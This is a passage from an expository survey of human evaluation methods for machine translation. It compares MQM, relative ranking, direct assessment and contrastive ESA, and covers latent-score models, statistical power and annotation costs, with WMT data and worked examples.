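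The error marks support part of this explanation. If two translations share a wrong phrase, a consistent rater should mark it in both. With pointwise MQM, raters marked the same words in both translations only 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. When the two translations were side by side, the figures rose to 68% and 79%. Marking an error in one translation and missing it in the other creates a false difference between them, which probably explains why pointwise MQM had so few ties.

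Raters also became more consistent across translations they had not seen together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% for English–German. Song and colleagues think the comparisons may have sharpened the raters' standards in general. Practice is another possible reason, since the raters made the pointwise judgements in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024.

As in the WMT rankings, raters agreed less when ranking longer segments. For English–German, alpha for ranking fell from 0.314 on the shortest third of the segments to 0.165 on the longest third. Alpha for side-by-side MQM fell less, from 0.361 to 0.285, and alpha for pointwise MQM did not decline steadily. Raters seem to lose much of the benefit of seeing two long paragraphs together when they compare them without taking notes.

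The three methods still put the systems in almost the same order. They agreed on all five Chinese–English pairs and on four of the five English–German pairs. The exception was ONLINE-A and ONLINE-Y. Both MQM methods put ONLINE-A significantly ahead, while ranking put ONLINE-Y slightly ahead, with a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.258). Raters had called this pair a tie in 37% of their ranking judgements, compared with 29% under side-by-side MQM and 17% under pointwise MQM. (The paper attaches the 37% to side-by-side MQM, evidently by mistake.)

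Song and colleagues found significant differences at the 5% level for eight of the ten pairs of systems with ranking, and for six with each version of MQM. These results don't clearly support their conclusion that ranking may miss subtle differences because it produces so many ties. Ties didn't generally prevent ranking from finding a difference, but we don't know the true order of the systems, so the results don't show that ranking was more accurate.

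The methods agreed much less on individual segments. Pointwise MQM and ranking gave the same result, including ties, for 57% of the Chinese–English comparisons and 54% of the English–German ones. The same raters could therefore reach nearly the same order of systems with both methods while often judging particular translations differently.

The differences in alpha are small enough to warrant caution, especially since Song and colleagues report no margins of error and acknowledge that the side-by-side methods did not significantly increase agreement among these experts. They also excluded one Chinese–English rater who marked far more errors than the others, which left 220 of the 377 segments for analysis. The raters worked on other projects between the tasks, and the study covered only news.

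Its pointwise method was also MQM, not DA, so the results can't show whether ranking produces more agreement than DA's slider. They do suggest that error marking and comparison work well together. WMT's contrastive ESA combines the two in a similar way, but raters also score each translation.

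## Why rankings do not show the size of a difference, and how far scores do

Even if all raters agreed about which of two translations was better, their rankings would leave out how much better it was. Suppose raters compare systems A and B on 100 segments and prefer A on 80 of them. The 80 wins could fit very different scores on a 100-point scale:

| Gap when A wins | Gap when B wins | A's win rate | Difference in average score |
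| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 2 points | 80% | A leads by 1.2 |
| 2 points | 30 points | 80% | B leads by 4.4 |

In the bottom row, A is 2 points better on 80% of segments but 30 points worse on the other 20%, so the average difference is (80 × 2 − 20 × 30) / 100 = −4.4. When A's wins are worth 2 points each, B has the higher average if its own wins are worth more than 8 points each. Collecting ten times as many rankings would make the 80% more precise, but it wouldn't show which row was true.

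### Frequent wins or a higher average

The average score matters more to someone who has to use everything a system produces. If a company pays editors to correct the output, fixing 20 badly garbled paragraphs can cost more than the company saves on 80 slightly smoother ones. The win rate matters more if both systems are reliable and differ mostly in style, or if the question is which translation a user would usually choose.

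Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, give the argument against counting wins: people may prefer a system's output more than half the time and still prefer its rival overall, because the system sometimes fails catastrophically. Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Better than Average*, argue the opposite. They want researchers to convert scores into wins and losses on each segment, because a few large gaps can determine an average. Here is a small example of their point:

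| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System C | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| System D | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

The averages are equal, but D is better on four segments out of five. Peyrard and colleagues consider it "a very peculiar scenario" for the better system to lose on most segments and win only on average. They think anyone who expects such a result should distrust the test.

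That goes too far for translation, where a single missing "not" can outweigh many small improvements in style. Their argument is stronger when the large gaps are likely to be errors, such as when an automatic metric gives a very low score to a correct paraphrase. When they reanalysed 296 sets of automatic scores for translation, summarisation, image captions and dialogue, the choice between mean, median and Bradley–Terry changed which system ranked best in about 30% of cases. The figure might be different for human ratings.

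An average can also hide failures. A system that scores 90 on every segment has the same average as one that scores 100 on nine segments out of ten and 0 on the tenth. For a medicine leaflet, the share of very low scores would be more useful than the average or the win rate.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose letting raters decide how much occasional failures should count. In their method, each person reads several outputs from two systems and estimates the probability that one system is better. They tested it by having 90 crowd workers judge stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The method recovered all five preferences they expected, while averages of five-point ratings recovered only two. Their expectations assumed that larger models write better stories, so the result is only indirect evidence of accuracy. They acknowledge that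 the method, like ranking, doesn't measure how much better a system is.

### What latent scores measure

Only the gaps between latent scores affect the predicted results, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two conventions: making the scores add up to 0, and giving a chosen system a score of 0.

The TrueSkill scores that Bojar and colleagues published for the 2016 news task add up to 0, apart from rounding, in each of the twelve language pairs. A score of 0 therefore means average among the systems entered for that pair. The weakest of the twelve Czech–English systems scored −1.48. Without it, the other eleven would each have scored about 0.13 lower, even if the gaps between them had stayed the same.

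The best German–English and Turkish–English systems both had a latent score of 0.82, but their average raw adequacy scores under direct assessment (DA) were 75.8 and 57.1. The latent scores could not have shown this difference, though some of it may be due to different workers and references.

The gaps between latent scores are also easy to misread. Suppose A's lead over B varies from segment to segment in a bell-shaped distribution, with average d and standard deviation s. The probability that A wins is then

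P(A beats B) = Φ(d / s)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Three cases show what this means:

| Average lead (d) | Spread of the lead (s) | A's win rate | Bradley–Terry gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 2 points | 84% | 1.67 |
| 20 points | 20 points | 84% | 1.67 |
| 2 points | 20 points | 54% | 0.16 |

A steady lead of 2 points can give the same latent gap as an erratic lead of 20. If the lead is about equally variable for every pair of systems, latent gaps can still be a reasonable guide to differences in average quality. They fail when system A usually beats system B by 2 points but sometimes loses by 30, because A's lead isn't spread evenly around its average.

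In the Bradley–Terry model, a system that wins a proportion p of its comparisons with another is ahead by ln(p / (1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. The gap is 2.2 for a win rate of 90%, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. If system B's translations were identical to system A's except for a missing full stop, careful raters might prefer A every time, and no finite gap would be large enough to fit the data.

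According to *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023), the estimated probability of a win can be 0 or 1 unless, however we divide the competitors into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* analyses this problem in detail. TrueSkill's gradual updates keep its scores finite, but a one-sided record can still push two systems' scores far apart.

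WMT's 2016 task on technical support texts had some very large gaps between systems' scores. Only two systems competed in English–Bulgarian, and they scored 5.26 and −5.26 after 1,769 comparisons. The two scores add up to 0, so only the gap of 10.52 is informative. English–Basque also had two systems, which scored 1.57 and −1.57.

The scores do not show that the Bulgarian systems differed three times as much in quality as the Basque ones. The winner may have been far better, or slightly better on a large majority of sentences. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 10.52 would mean losing about once in 37,000 comparisons, a rate that 1,769 comparisons could never establish. That conversion doesn't apply to WMT's scores, because TrueSkill uses a different scale. The preference also wasn't unanimous, since kappa between raters was only 0.447.

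The pool may affect the scale as well. In the same task, the gap between the best and worst systems was 1.15 for English–Czech, with five systems, and 2.10 for English–German, with ten. The English–Czech systems may really have been closer in quality, but we can't tell from the latent scores alone.

In the 2016 news task, we can compare latent scores with raw DA averages for the same systems. For Czech–English they match remarkably well:

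| System | Latent score | Average raw DA score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UEDIN-NMT | 0.62 | 75.4 |
| JHU-PBMT | 0.32 | 72.6 |
| CU-MRGTREES | −1.48 | 55.8 |

The top two are 0.30 apart in latent score and 2.8 points apart in DA, while JHU-PBMT is 1.80 and 16.8 points ahead of CU-MRGTREES. In both cases, one latent unit corresponds to about 9.3 DA points. But the rate is different in other language pairs, as the gaps between the systems that came first and last in the official ranking show:

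| Language pair | Latent gap | Raw DA gap | DA points per latent unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian–English | 1.84 | 11.5 | 6.3 |
| German–English | 1.75 | 11.8 | 6.7 |
| Czech–English | 2.10 | 19.6 | 9.3 |
| English–Russian | 2.05 | 25.3 | 12.3 |

The DA workers may have used the slider differently in each language pair, so some of this variation could come from DA. Still, no single conversion from latent gaps to DA points works across language pairs. The high correlations between the two methods in 2016 don't contradict this, because a correlation is the same whether one latent unit corresponds to 6 points or 12.

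### Are equal steps on the slider equal?

Direct assessment records the size of differences, but averaging the scores assumes that one point represents the same difference in quality everywhere on the scale. Suppose system A scores 75 and 40 on two segments and system B scores 70 and 45. Both average 57.5, because A's 5-point lead on the first segment cancels B's on the second.

Suppose system A's two translations score 40 and 75, and system B's score 45 and 70. Both systems average 57.5, but they are tied only if the step from 40 to 45 is worth as much as the step from 70 to 75. The first step might make the translation understandable, while the second might only remove an awkward phrase. If scores of 40, 45, 70 and 75 were really worth 20, 35, 70 and 75, A would average 47.5 and B 52.5. The systems would no longer be tied, even though the order of the individual translations would be the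 same.

Standardising the scores wouldn't help, because it only shifts and stretches each rater's scale.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that researchers can't verify whether raters see the steps on a rating scale as equal. They cite a survey of 38 papers that used such scales to evaluate generated text. Of these, 31 treated the steps as equal, and only one gave a reason.

They also show that ratings on a coarse scale can reverse a preference even if the steps are equal. Suppose a rater judges quality from 0 to 5 and rounds up to a whole number. System X's texts all have a quality of 3.0, so they all get a 3. Half of system Y's texts have a quality of 2.1 and get a 3, and the other half have a quality of 3.1 and get a 4. X has the higher average quality, 3.0 against 2.6, but Y has the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3.

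On a slider with 100 positions, rounding changes a score by no more than about a point, which is a good reason to prefer it to a five-point scale. But raters may still space their scores unevenly.

Some conclusions don't depend on how the scale is spaced. Suppose that at every cut-off from 0 to 100, A's share of segments above the cut-off is at least as large as B's. A's average will then be at least as high as B's however we stretch or squeeze the scale, provided that better translations still get higher scores. The tied systems, A with scores of 75 and 40 and B with 70 and 45, fail this test because A has more segments above 72 but fewer above 42. Organisers could run the same check on real DA scores.

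Averaging scores over several people requires another assumption, because raters use the scale differently. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on a result from economics, which says that we can combine people's ratings if they all agree on the best and worst possible outcomes and all give the best outcome one value and the worst another. They therefore recommend showing raters an ideal example and a very bad one.

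They regard WMT's direct assessment as close to their recommendations because it uses a continuous scale and a reference translation. However, the reference fixes only the top of the scale. The degraded translations in the hidden checks don't fix the bottom, because nobody tells raters that these are the worst possible answers. Even if two raters agree on what deserves a 0 and a 100, they may disagree on what deserves a 50.

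### Ceilings, labels and changed instructions

A slider also has a maximum, so even a translation that is better than the reference can't score more than 100. Suppose one system's translations would score 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 on a longer scale, and another's would score 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100. The averages on that scale are 100 and 97. On the slider, the 110 and 120 both become 100, so the averages are 94 and 97, and the second system comes out ahead.

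Scores become less reliable as a measure of the size of a difference as systems improve, because the scale has an upper limit. WMT's best Spanish scores in 2024 averaged 95.5, which left at most 4.5 points for later improvement. A small gap near the top may therefore mean that two systems are nearly equal, or that the limit hides a larger difference. In a ranking, raters can still prefer one of two excellent translations.

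In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) avoided labels on the slider because positive and negative labels may not be true opposites, and a label meant to be neutral can have a meaning of its own. They also used the same scale for every quality they measured, reasoning that any bias in the scale would then be the same throughout.

Subtracting one system's average score from another's removes a bias that adds the same amount to every score. It doesn't correct for a scale that squeezes scores near the top, which shrinks the gaps between good systems more than the gaps between bad ones. Removing the scale's labels also doesn't stop wording from influencing scores, because raters still respond to a statement. One rater could take "adequately expresses the meaning" as a low standard and another as a high one.

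The same problem affects comparisons between years. Since adopting DA, WMT has at different times shown raters the source instead of the reference, added labels to the scale, and asked them to mark errors before scoring. If a system's average rose by 3 points after one of these changes, the translations might not have improved. To separate the effect of the change from a difference in quality, organisers would need raters to score some of the same translations under both the old and new procedures.

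### Measuring progress from 2007 to 2012

The main attempt to measure progress with DA avoided this problem by collecting new scores for old translations. Graham and colleagues took the best system from WMT's 2007 campaign and the best from 2012 for each of seven language pairs: English to and from German, French and Spanish, and Czech to English. Workers on Mechanical Turk scored both years' translations in the same sets of 100, with the same question and slider. Almost a thousand people gave more than 220,000 scores, of which about 140,000 came from workers who passed the hidden checks.

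The two systems had translated different texts, and the 2012 texts might have been harder. Graham and colleagues therefore had one current system translate the texts from both years, and used the change in its score to measure the change in difficulty:

gain = (best 2012 − best 2007) + (current system on 2007 texts − current system on 2012 texts)

These are the averages over the seven language pairs:

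| | Fluency | Adequacy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best 2007 system | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| Best 2012 system | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| Current system on 2007 texts | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| Current system on 2012 texts | 58.2 | 56.7 |
| Estimated gain | 10.4 | 10.3 |

Most of the estimated gain in adequacy comes from the correction for difficulty. The best systems' scores rose by only 2.0 points between the two years, and the correction added 8.3. The results for each language pair show how much depends on it:

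| Language pair | Change in adequacy score | Correction for difficulty | Estimated gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Czech–English | +5.7 | 14.9 | 20.6 |
| German–English | +3.3 | 11.0 | 14.3 |
| English–Spanish | +4.7 | 7.1 | 11.8 |
| Spanish–English | −3.3 | 11.1 | 7.8 |
| French–English | −1.2 | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| English–French | +5.1 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| English–German | 0.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

For Spanish–English, the 2012 winner scored lower than the 2007 winner, but the correction turned the loss into a gain. For English–German fluency, the 2012 winner scored 1.8 points higher than the 2007 winner, but the current system also scored 1.8 points higher on the 2012 texts, so the correction left no gain.

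Each estimate combines four averages, so it carries the random error of all four. If individual scores are independent and have a standard deviation of about 25 points, the margin of error for one language pair is about ±2.5 points. The Czech–English gain is far too large to be due to chance, while the English–German gain is barely distinguishable from zero.

The correction assumes that the harder texts would have lowered the older systems' scores by as many points as they lowered the current system's. The current system's score dropped from 65.0 to 56.7, while the older ones scored around 55, so the correction also assumes that a point represents about the same difference in quality at different levels of the scale.

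Another risk is that the current system was trained on the 2007 texts, which WMT had published years earlier with their reference translations. It would then have done unusually well on them. For Czech–English, its BLEU score was 52.3 on the 2007 texts and 25.0 on the 2012 texts. Graham and colleagues suggest that harder texts may cause more trouble in language pairs that are already difficult. That explanation is plausible, but so is training on the 2007 texts, which would make the correction too large.

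Automatic metric scores also rose, by 13.5 points for BLEU and 7.1 for METEOR, another metric that compares translations with a reference. These gains are weak confirmation because they use the same correction. Before that correction, the METEOR score had fallen by 1.0.

In 2007 the best system's adequacy score was 11.0 points below the current system's score on the same texts, and in 2012 it was 0.7 below. The estimated gain of 10.3 points is the amount by which that gap shrank. The study measured progress relative to a fixed system, so it needed a scale with equal steps but not an absolute one. It is good evidence that DA can compare systems from different years when the same raters score both, but not that we can subtract one campaign's published average from another's.

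Rankings can use fixed systems for the same purpose. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English that uses a language model as the judge, compares every new system with the same 20 older ones. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons and the stored judgements among the 20, so later entrants can't change an earlier system's score. The gaps between scores still reflect how consistently one system beats another. A new system that beat all 20 every time would have no finite score.

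## How many judgements each protocol needs and what they cost

A campaign with n systems contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 12 systems form 66 pairs and 20 form 190. Suppose the organisers want 500 comparisons for every pair under relative ranking (RR), or 1,000 scores for every system under direct assessment (DA):

| Systems | Pairs | Comparisons needed | Scores needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 66 | 33,000 | 12,000 |
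| 20 | 190 | 95,000 | 20,000 |

Going from 12 to 20 systems nearly triples the number of comparisons needed but increases the number of scores by only two-thirds. This is because comparing A with B gives direct evidence about that pair alone, whereas a score for A can be used to compare it with any other system.

The table exaggerates ranking's disadvantage, because organisers don't need enough judgements to decide each pair separately. If A usually beats C and C usually beats B, they can use a model such as TrueSkill to infer that A is probably better than B. Under Bradley–Terry, if the systems are about equally strong, the precision of the estimated difference between two systems depends mainly on how many comparisons each system is in, regardless of which systems it is compared with. The total number of judgements needed then grows in proportion to n, as it does for scores.

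Graham and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that the number of rankings needed grows with the square of the number of systems. One reason may be that twenty systems spread over the same range of quality as twelve are closer together and so harder to separate, but that also increases the number of judgements needed for direct assessment.

### What one ranking yields

A five-way ranking gives ten pairwise results from five translations, whereas a rater comparing the same pairs separately would have to read twenty. The ten results provide less evidence than ten independent comparisons because some follow from others. For example, a rater who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. Without ties, there are only 120 ways to rank five translations, but 1,024 possible outcomes for ten independent comparisons. Showing translations together can also save time when raters score them.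 With contrastive ESA, Zouhar and colleagues cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds by showing three translations at once.

Merging identical outputs also saved effort in 2016, when 32,499 five-way rankings produced 569,287 pairwise results instead of 324,990. The extra results required no additional annotation, but they are copies of existing judgements or automatic ties, so they add less evidence than the same number of new comparisons would.

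This method would also work for DA, since one score could apply to every system that produced the same sentence. WMT didn't do this in its 2016 trial, which makes the costs harder to compare.

### The 2016 trial

For the official ranking, people using 150 annotator accounts spent about 939 hours judging 138 systems in 12 translation directions. The person who worked longest spent more than 99 hours. A page of three rankings took 5 minutes 12 seconds on average, or about 21 seconds per translation. For the DA trial, workers on Mechanical Turk scored 63 of the systems, in seven directions. They gave 341,520 adequacy scores, of which 168,000 remained after filtering, and 130,720 fluency scores, of which 57,120 remained.

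Bojar and colleagues report the correlations between the TrueSkill scores and the standardised adequacy scores. The last column, counted from the published scores, shows how many pairs of systems the two methods put in opposite orders:

| Language pair | Systems | Correlation | Pairs in opposite orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Czech–English | 6 | 0.997 | 1 of 15 |
| Finnish–English | 9 | 0.996 | 3 of 36 |
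| Turkish–English | 9 | 0.988 | 1 of 36 |
| English–Russian | 12 | 0.975 | 8 of 66 |
| German–English | 10 | 0.964 | 2 of 45 |
| Russian–English | 10 | 0.961 | 6 of 45 |
| Romanian–English | 7 | 0.920 | 1 of 21 |

Two methods can correlate highly and still rank systems differently. For Finnish–English, the correlation is nearly perfect, yet the methods disagreed about which system was best. Romanian–English has the lowest correlation, but the methods reversed only one pair of systems. Outlying systems can inflate a correlation, as one did for Russian–English, so Wei and Jia recommend counting pairs of systems instead in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021).

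The Czech–English figure also comes from an easier comparison than the official one. DA covered only six of the twelve systems, leaving out the six tuning entries, which ranking had struggled to separate. The correlation is still about 0.98 without the outlier CU-MRGTREES, but that leaves only five systems.

Across all seven language pairs, the two methods ordered 22 of 264 system pairs differently. They disagreed on only 7 of the 202 pairs that the official ranking had placed in different clusters (3%), but on 15 of the 62 pairs that shared a cluster (24%). If two systems were equal, we would expect the methods to disagree half the time. So the methods agreed fairly well even on close systems, but a correlation of 0.96 or 0.99 does not justify trusting either method's order within a cluster.

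### Eight hours or two and a half

At the 2016 conference, Graham estimated in *Direct Assessment* that ranking took about 8 hours of work per system and that DA would take about 2.5. WMT asked each team for 100 pages of rankings per system, at about 5 minutes a page. Graham thought 500 scores per system might be enough for DA, though some cases might need more, and allowed half an hour for every 100 scores.

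One hundred pages contain 300 rankings, or 1,500 translations, so 8 hours of ranking allows about 20 seconds per translation, compared with 18 for DA. Nearly all of DA's estimated saving therefore comes from judging a third as many translations. The 8 hours was also WMT's quota for participants, and nobody had shown that ranking needed that much time.

Graham's slides plot the share of significant differences against the number of judgements. Direct assessment found almost as many significant differences as relative ranking, even though only the ranking results included extra comparisons from identical outputs. Graham called this "really an unfair comparison" and proposed repeating it without the extra comparisons.

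The estimate for DA also leaves out the extra work that the quality checks require. Only 80 of the 100 items in a set count towards the results, and about half of the scores passed the filter in 2016. Getting 500 usable scores would therefore take about 13 sets, or 6.4 hours of workers' time at Graham's rate. The true figure may be lower, because people who fail the checks have often rushed. Even so, the saving in total working time looks much smaller than the difference between 8 hours and 2.5, although DA clearly saved researchers' time.

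Graham and colleagues put the cost of their Spanish study at about US$40 per system for either adequacy or fluency. This was low at least as much because of low pay as because of the method. Reliable workers took 25.5 seconds per adequacy score for Spanish–English, so a set of 100 took about 42 minutes and paid $0.90, or roughly $1.27 an hour.

The same study reports that WMT's 2012 rankings took 50.9 seconds per translation, twice as long as an adequacy score. Collecting a fluency score as well adds 12.3 seconds, which removes about half of the time saved. WMT's 2016 rankings took 21 seconds per translation, which suggests that DA isn't always faster.

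All of this assumes there are enough workers. In 2016 Mechanical Turk had enough to judge every direction into English, but only one direction out of English, English–Russian. Graham concluded that participants would still have to judge the other five directions themselves. Even a successful crowd evaluation can depend on few people. In the Spanish study, 21 workers supplied all the usable adequacy scores for English–Spanish.

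### The Spanish–English replication

The strongest evidence that DA needs fewer judgements comes from that study, in which Graham and colleagues evaluated WMT's 2012 systems again. They limited DA to the same number of judgements per system as the published rankings (475 for Spanish–English and 670 for English–Spanish), counting each pairwise result as one judgement. This is the share of system pairs that each method separated:

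| Significance level | Spanish–English, RR | Spanish–English, DA | English–Spanish, RR | English–Spanish, DA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19.7% | 69.7% | 16.4% | 65.5% |
| 1% | 6.1% | 56.1% | 5.5% | 52.7% |

At the 5% level, direct assessment found a significant difference in 46 of the 66 pairs of Spanish–English systems, and relative ranking found one in 13. With all the scores included, direct assessment also showed the same system to be the clear winner in both translation directions, whereas the official rankings had shown no clear winner in either.

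Much of this advantage probably comes from the statistical tests. For ranking, Graham and colleagues used a sign test, which counts how often one system beat the other head to head. With 475 results per system, each of the 66 pairs had at most about 86 results. The DA test could use all 475 scores for each system in every comparison. A model such as TrueSkill would have used the ranking data more fully by including results against other opponents.

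Equal numbers of judgements didn't mean equal effort, because the DA figures count only usable scores. For Spanish–English adequacy, the team had paid for about twice as many sets as it could use. The study is good evidence that averaging scores separates systems far better than counting head-to-head wins, but it doesn't show that DA would beat ranking by the same margin if both used the best available analysis.

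### How many judgements a small gap needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test finds a significant difference when there really is one. If two systems' averages differ by d points and individual scores have a standard deviation of s, the number of scores needed for each system is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × s² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 1.28 to a power of 90%. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) gives a standard deviation of 29.4 for crowd workers' scores at WMT in 2021. Detecting a gap of 2 points would therefore take 2 × 10.5 × 864 / 4, or about 4,500 scores per system. At 18 seconds each, they would take about 23 hours.

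| True gap | Scores needed per system |
| --- | --- |
| 10 points | 180 |
| 5 points | 730 |
| 2 points | 4,500 |
| 1 point | 18,200 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many scores. By this calculation, Graham's 500 scores per system would reliably reveal a gap of about 6 points. In the 2016 trial, the German–English systems in second to eighth place had raw averages between 70.2 and 72.7. With about 3,400 scores per system, the trial could detect a gap of roughly 2.3 points, so it had little chance of separating most of them. Fewer scores are needed if raters are more consistent, or if a paired test can compare the two systems' scores on the same segments.

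Wei and Jia calculate that even a rater who always gives a translation its correct score would need at least 10,000 judgements to detect a 1-point difference between systems. Every system translates some sentences better than others, so the averages would still vary with the choice of sentences. They also estimate that BERTScore, an automatic metric, identified the better of two WMT systems about as reliably as a human evaluation with 600 judgements per system. "Better" here means the system that crowd workers would prefer on average, so the result doesn't show that the metric is as good as an expert.

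Wei and colleagues analysed 4,004 comparisons between two systems from Microsoft's internal evaluations, each with about 600 DA scores per system. For English–French, the comparisons were reliably significant only when the observed difference was at least 3.8 points, but the median difference was 1.2. For English–German, the figures were 3.5 and 0.7. Simulations suggested that a 1-point gap in English–French would need 3,434 scores for the two systems together, and a 2-point gap 856. These numbers are much lower than those in the table, but Wei and colleagues treat them as lower bounds, and the real comparisons suggest this is correct.

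For preferences, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a similar formula:

n = 2.63 / (p − 0.5)²

Here p is the better system's win rate, excluding ties, and the significance level and power are the same as before. Detecting a win rate of 60% takes 263 comparisons, 56% takes 731, and 51% takes about 26,000.

If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 29.4, a system that is 2 points better on average gets the higher score about 52% of the time. According to the two formulas, detecting that difference by ranking would take about 7,100 comparisons, or 14,200 translations read in pairs, while DA would take about 9,100 translations. Ranking needs more because it discards the size of each difference.

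But this calculation treats a comparison as two unrelated scores. The rater's strictness and the difficulty of the sentence affect both translations equally, so comparing them directly removes that noise. If such shared influences account for more than about 36% of the variation in scores, ranking in pairs needs fewer readings than DA.

Small studies can also miss real preferences or overstate them. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) uses the example of a system that 65% of people prefer. A sample of 100 people would detect the preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, at least 18 (72%) must prefer the same system for a significant result, so any significant result in that system's favour would overstate the 65% preference.

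### Spending a fixed budget

For a system ranking, a second opinion on the same translation is worth less than a first opinion on a new one. Wei and colleagues attribute about 23% of the variance in the 2021 scores to real differences between translations and the rest to raters. With those figures, here is the standard error of a system's average for three ways of using 1,000 scores:

| Segments | Scores per segment | Standard error |
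| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.93 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.03 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.63 points |

Scoring the same segments repeatedly reduces the noise from raters but not the risk that those segments are unusual. Riley and colleagues confirmed this with real MQM ratings, finding that rankings were more stable with one rating per translation than with two ratings for half as many documents.

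For the same reason, the sample size for a significance test should be the number of different texts, as Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019) argue in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*. Suppose one system's translations have a 47% chance of scoring lower than another's. The test WMT used would detect this difference 81% of the time with about 1,500 segments, but 8% of the time with 55 documents. Such a low detection rate is a serious weakness in a study of whether a system matches human translators.

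Organisers can also collect fewer judgements by stopping early when a result is clear. Testing after every batch at the 5% level would raise the risk of a false positive, so Wei and colleagues planned three tests and declared a difference only if the p-value at one of them was below 0.0221. They also stopped, without declaring a difference, if the p-value was above 0.5. In simulations based on the Microsoft data, this procedure needed an average of 990 judgements to match the statistical power of 1,200, or 18% fewer. They tested it only for comparisons between two systems, and a league table would need a different procedure.

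TrueSkill saves effort in a similar way, by favouring comparisons between closely matched systems so that fewer judgements go to pairs with an obvious winner. Choosing texts adaptively is less promising. Lee shows mathematically that if every kind of text is about equally informative, no way of dividing judgements among the kinds does much better than sampling each in proportion to how common it is. Concentrating on some texts helps only when most of the difference between two systems appears in a few kinds of text, which Lee found was unusual in public comparisons of chatbots.

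## Scoring several translations side by side

Ranking lets raters compare translations directly, while direct assessment (DA) records the size of the differences. Several research groups have tried to combine both advantages by showing raters a few translations of the same text on one screen and asking them to score each one.

### Judging together and judging alone

In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee showed that people's preference between two options can reverse depending on whether they see the options together or separately. He called these situations joint and separate evaluation. In one experiment, people imagined buying a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one ($27 on average, against $19). Among people who saw only one, offers were higher for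 the dictionary in good condition ($24, against $20). A torn cover is obviously a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another dictionary to compare.

A rater can notice a clumsy phrase without seeing another translation, but a flat version of a joke may seem acceptable until another translation shows that the joke could have been funny in the target language too. Comparison can therefore change what raters notice, as well as how consistent they are. That isn't always an advantage, since most readers see only one translation.

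Zouhar and colleagues cite Hsee's work in support of their method, contrastive Error Span Annotation (cESA). They expect raters to judge better when they can see the range of possible translations, to find a mistake more easily after finding it in another translation, and to save time by reading the source once for several translations.

### RankME and EASL

Two earlier methods also combined comparison with scores. In RankME, which Novikova, Dušek and Rieser published in 2018, raters saw a reference text with a fixed value and scored several outputs relative to it. If the reference was worth 100, an output that seemed twice as good would get 200. The scale has no maximum, unlike a slider that ends at 100. Novikova and colleagues tested the method on automatically written restaurant descriptions and found that it gave more reliable and consistent ratings than traditional methods.

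Sakaguchi and Van Durme, who had helped adapt TrueSkill to translation, published EASL in the same year. Raters score several items on one screen with sliders. For each item, a program keeps a probability distribution over possible scores, which narrows as more scores arrive. It then selects items whose scores are still uncertain and shows them beside others of similar estimated quality. TrueSkill also favours close matches, but it collects wins and losses instead of scores. In Sakaguchi and Van Durme's tests, EASL's results correlated better with the correct values than results from DA or pairwise comparison did, and it needed fewer judgements.

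### How contrastive ESA works

In cESA, raters see a source document divided into segments, with each system's translation in its own column. The source can also be a video or include a screenshot. As in ordinary ESA, raters mark errors in each translation and then score each segment. They can use a "[MISSING]" tag to mark text that a system left out. They can also return to earlier screens and change their scores, which DA did not allow.

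Scores go up in steps of 5, so there are 21 possible values. Rounding to the nearest step moves a score by at most 2.5 points, and a small slip of the mouse matters less than on a 100-point slider. A rater who used only the scores from 83 to 87, as one did in WMT's 2022 calibration sets, would have to give every translation 85.

The guidelines describe five bands of scores:

| Score | Label | Work still needed |
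| --- | --- | --- |
| 85–100 | Very good | Little or no proofreading |
| 65–80 | Good | Light proofreading |
| 45–60 | Acceptable | Substantial revision |
| 25–40 | Borderline | Major rewrite |
| 0–20 | Not acceptable | Complete retranslation |

This is more concrete than the earlier ESA guidelines, in which 33 meant "flawed" and 66 meant "good". But each band combines a level of meaning with a level of naturalness, and the two can conflict. Translation C of the museum sentence, for example, needs only a small correction but gives the wrong opening hours. One rater could reasonably call it good because it is easy to fix, and another could call it unacceptable because it is misleading.

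### The English–Japanese experiment

Zouhar and colleagues tested cESA on 97 segments from the English–Japanese part of WMT's 2025 campaign. The segments came from 38 documents, including news, social media posts and videos. The raters were professional translators.

The main experiment covered nine machine translation systems and a human translation. Two of the ten appeared twice, to test whether raters would give the same translation the same score, so each document had twelve versions. Raters saw one, two, three or four versions per screen, so a document took twelve, six, four or three screens. Each rater judged all the versions of a given document in only one of these layouts, and a second group of raters repeated the whole evaluation.

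| Outputs per screen | Time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Difference between raters | Difference for the same rater | Stability |
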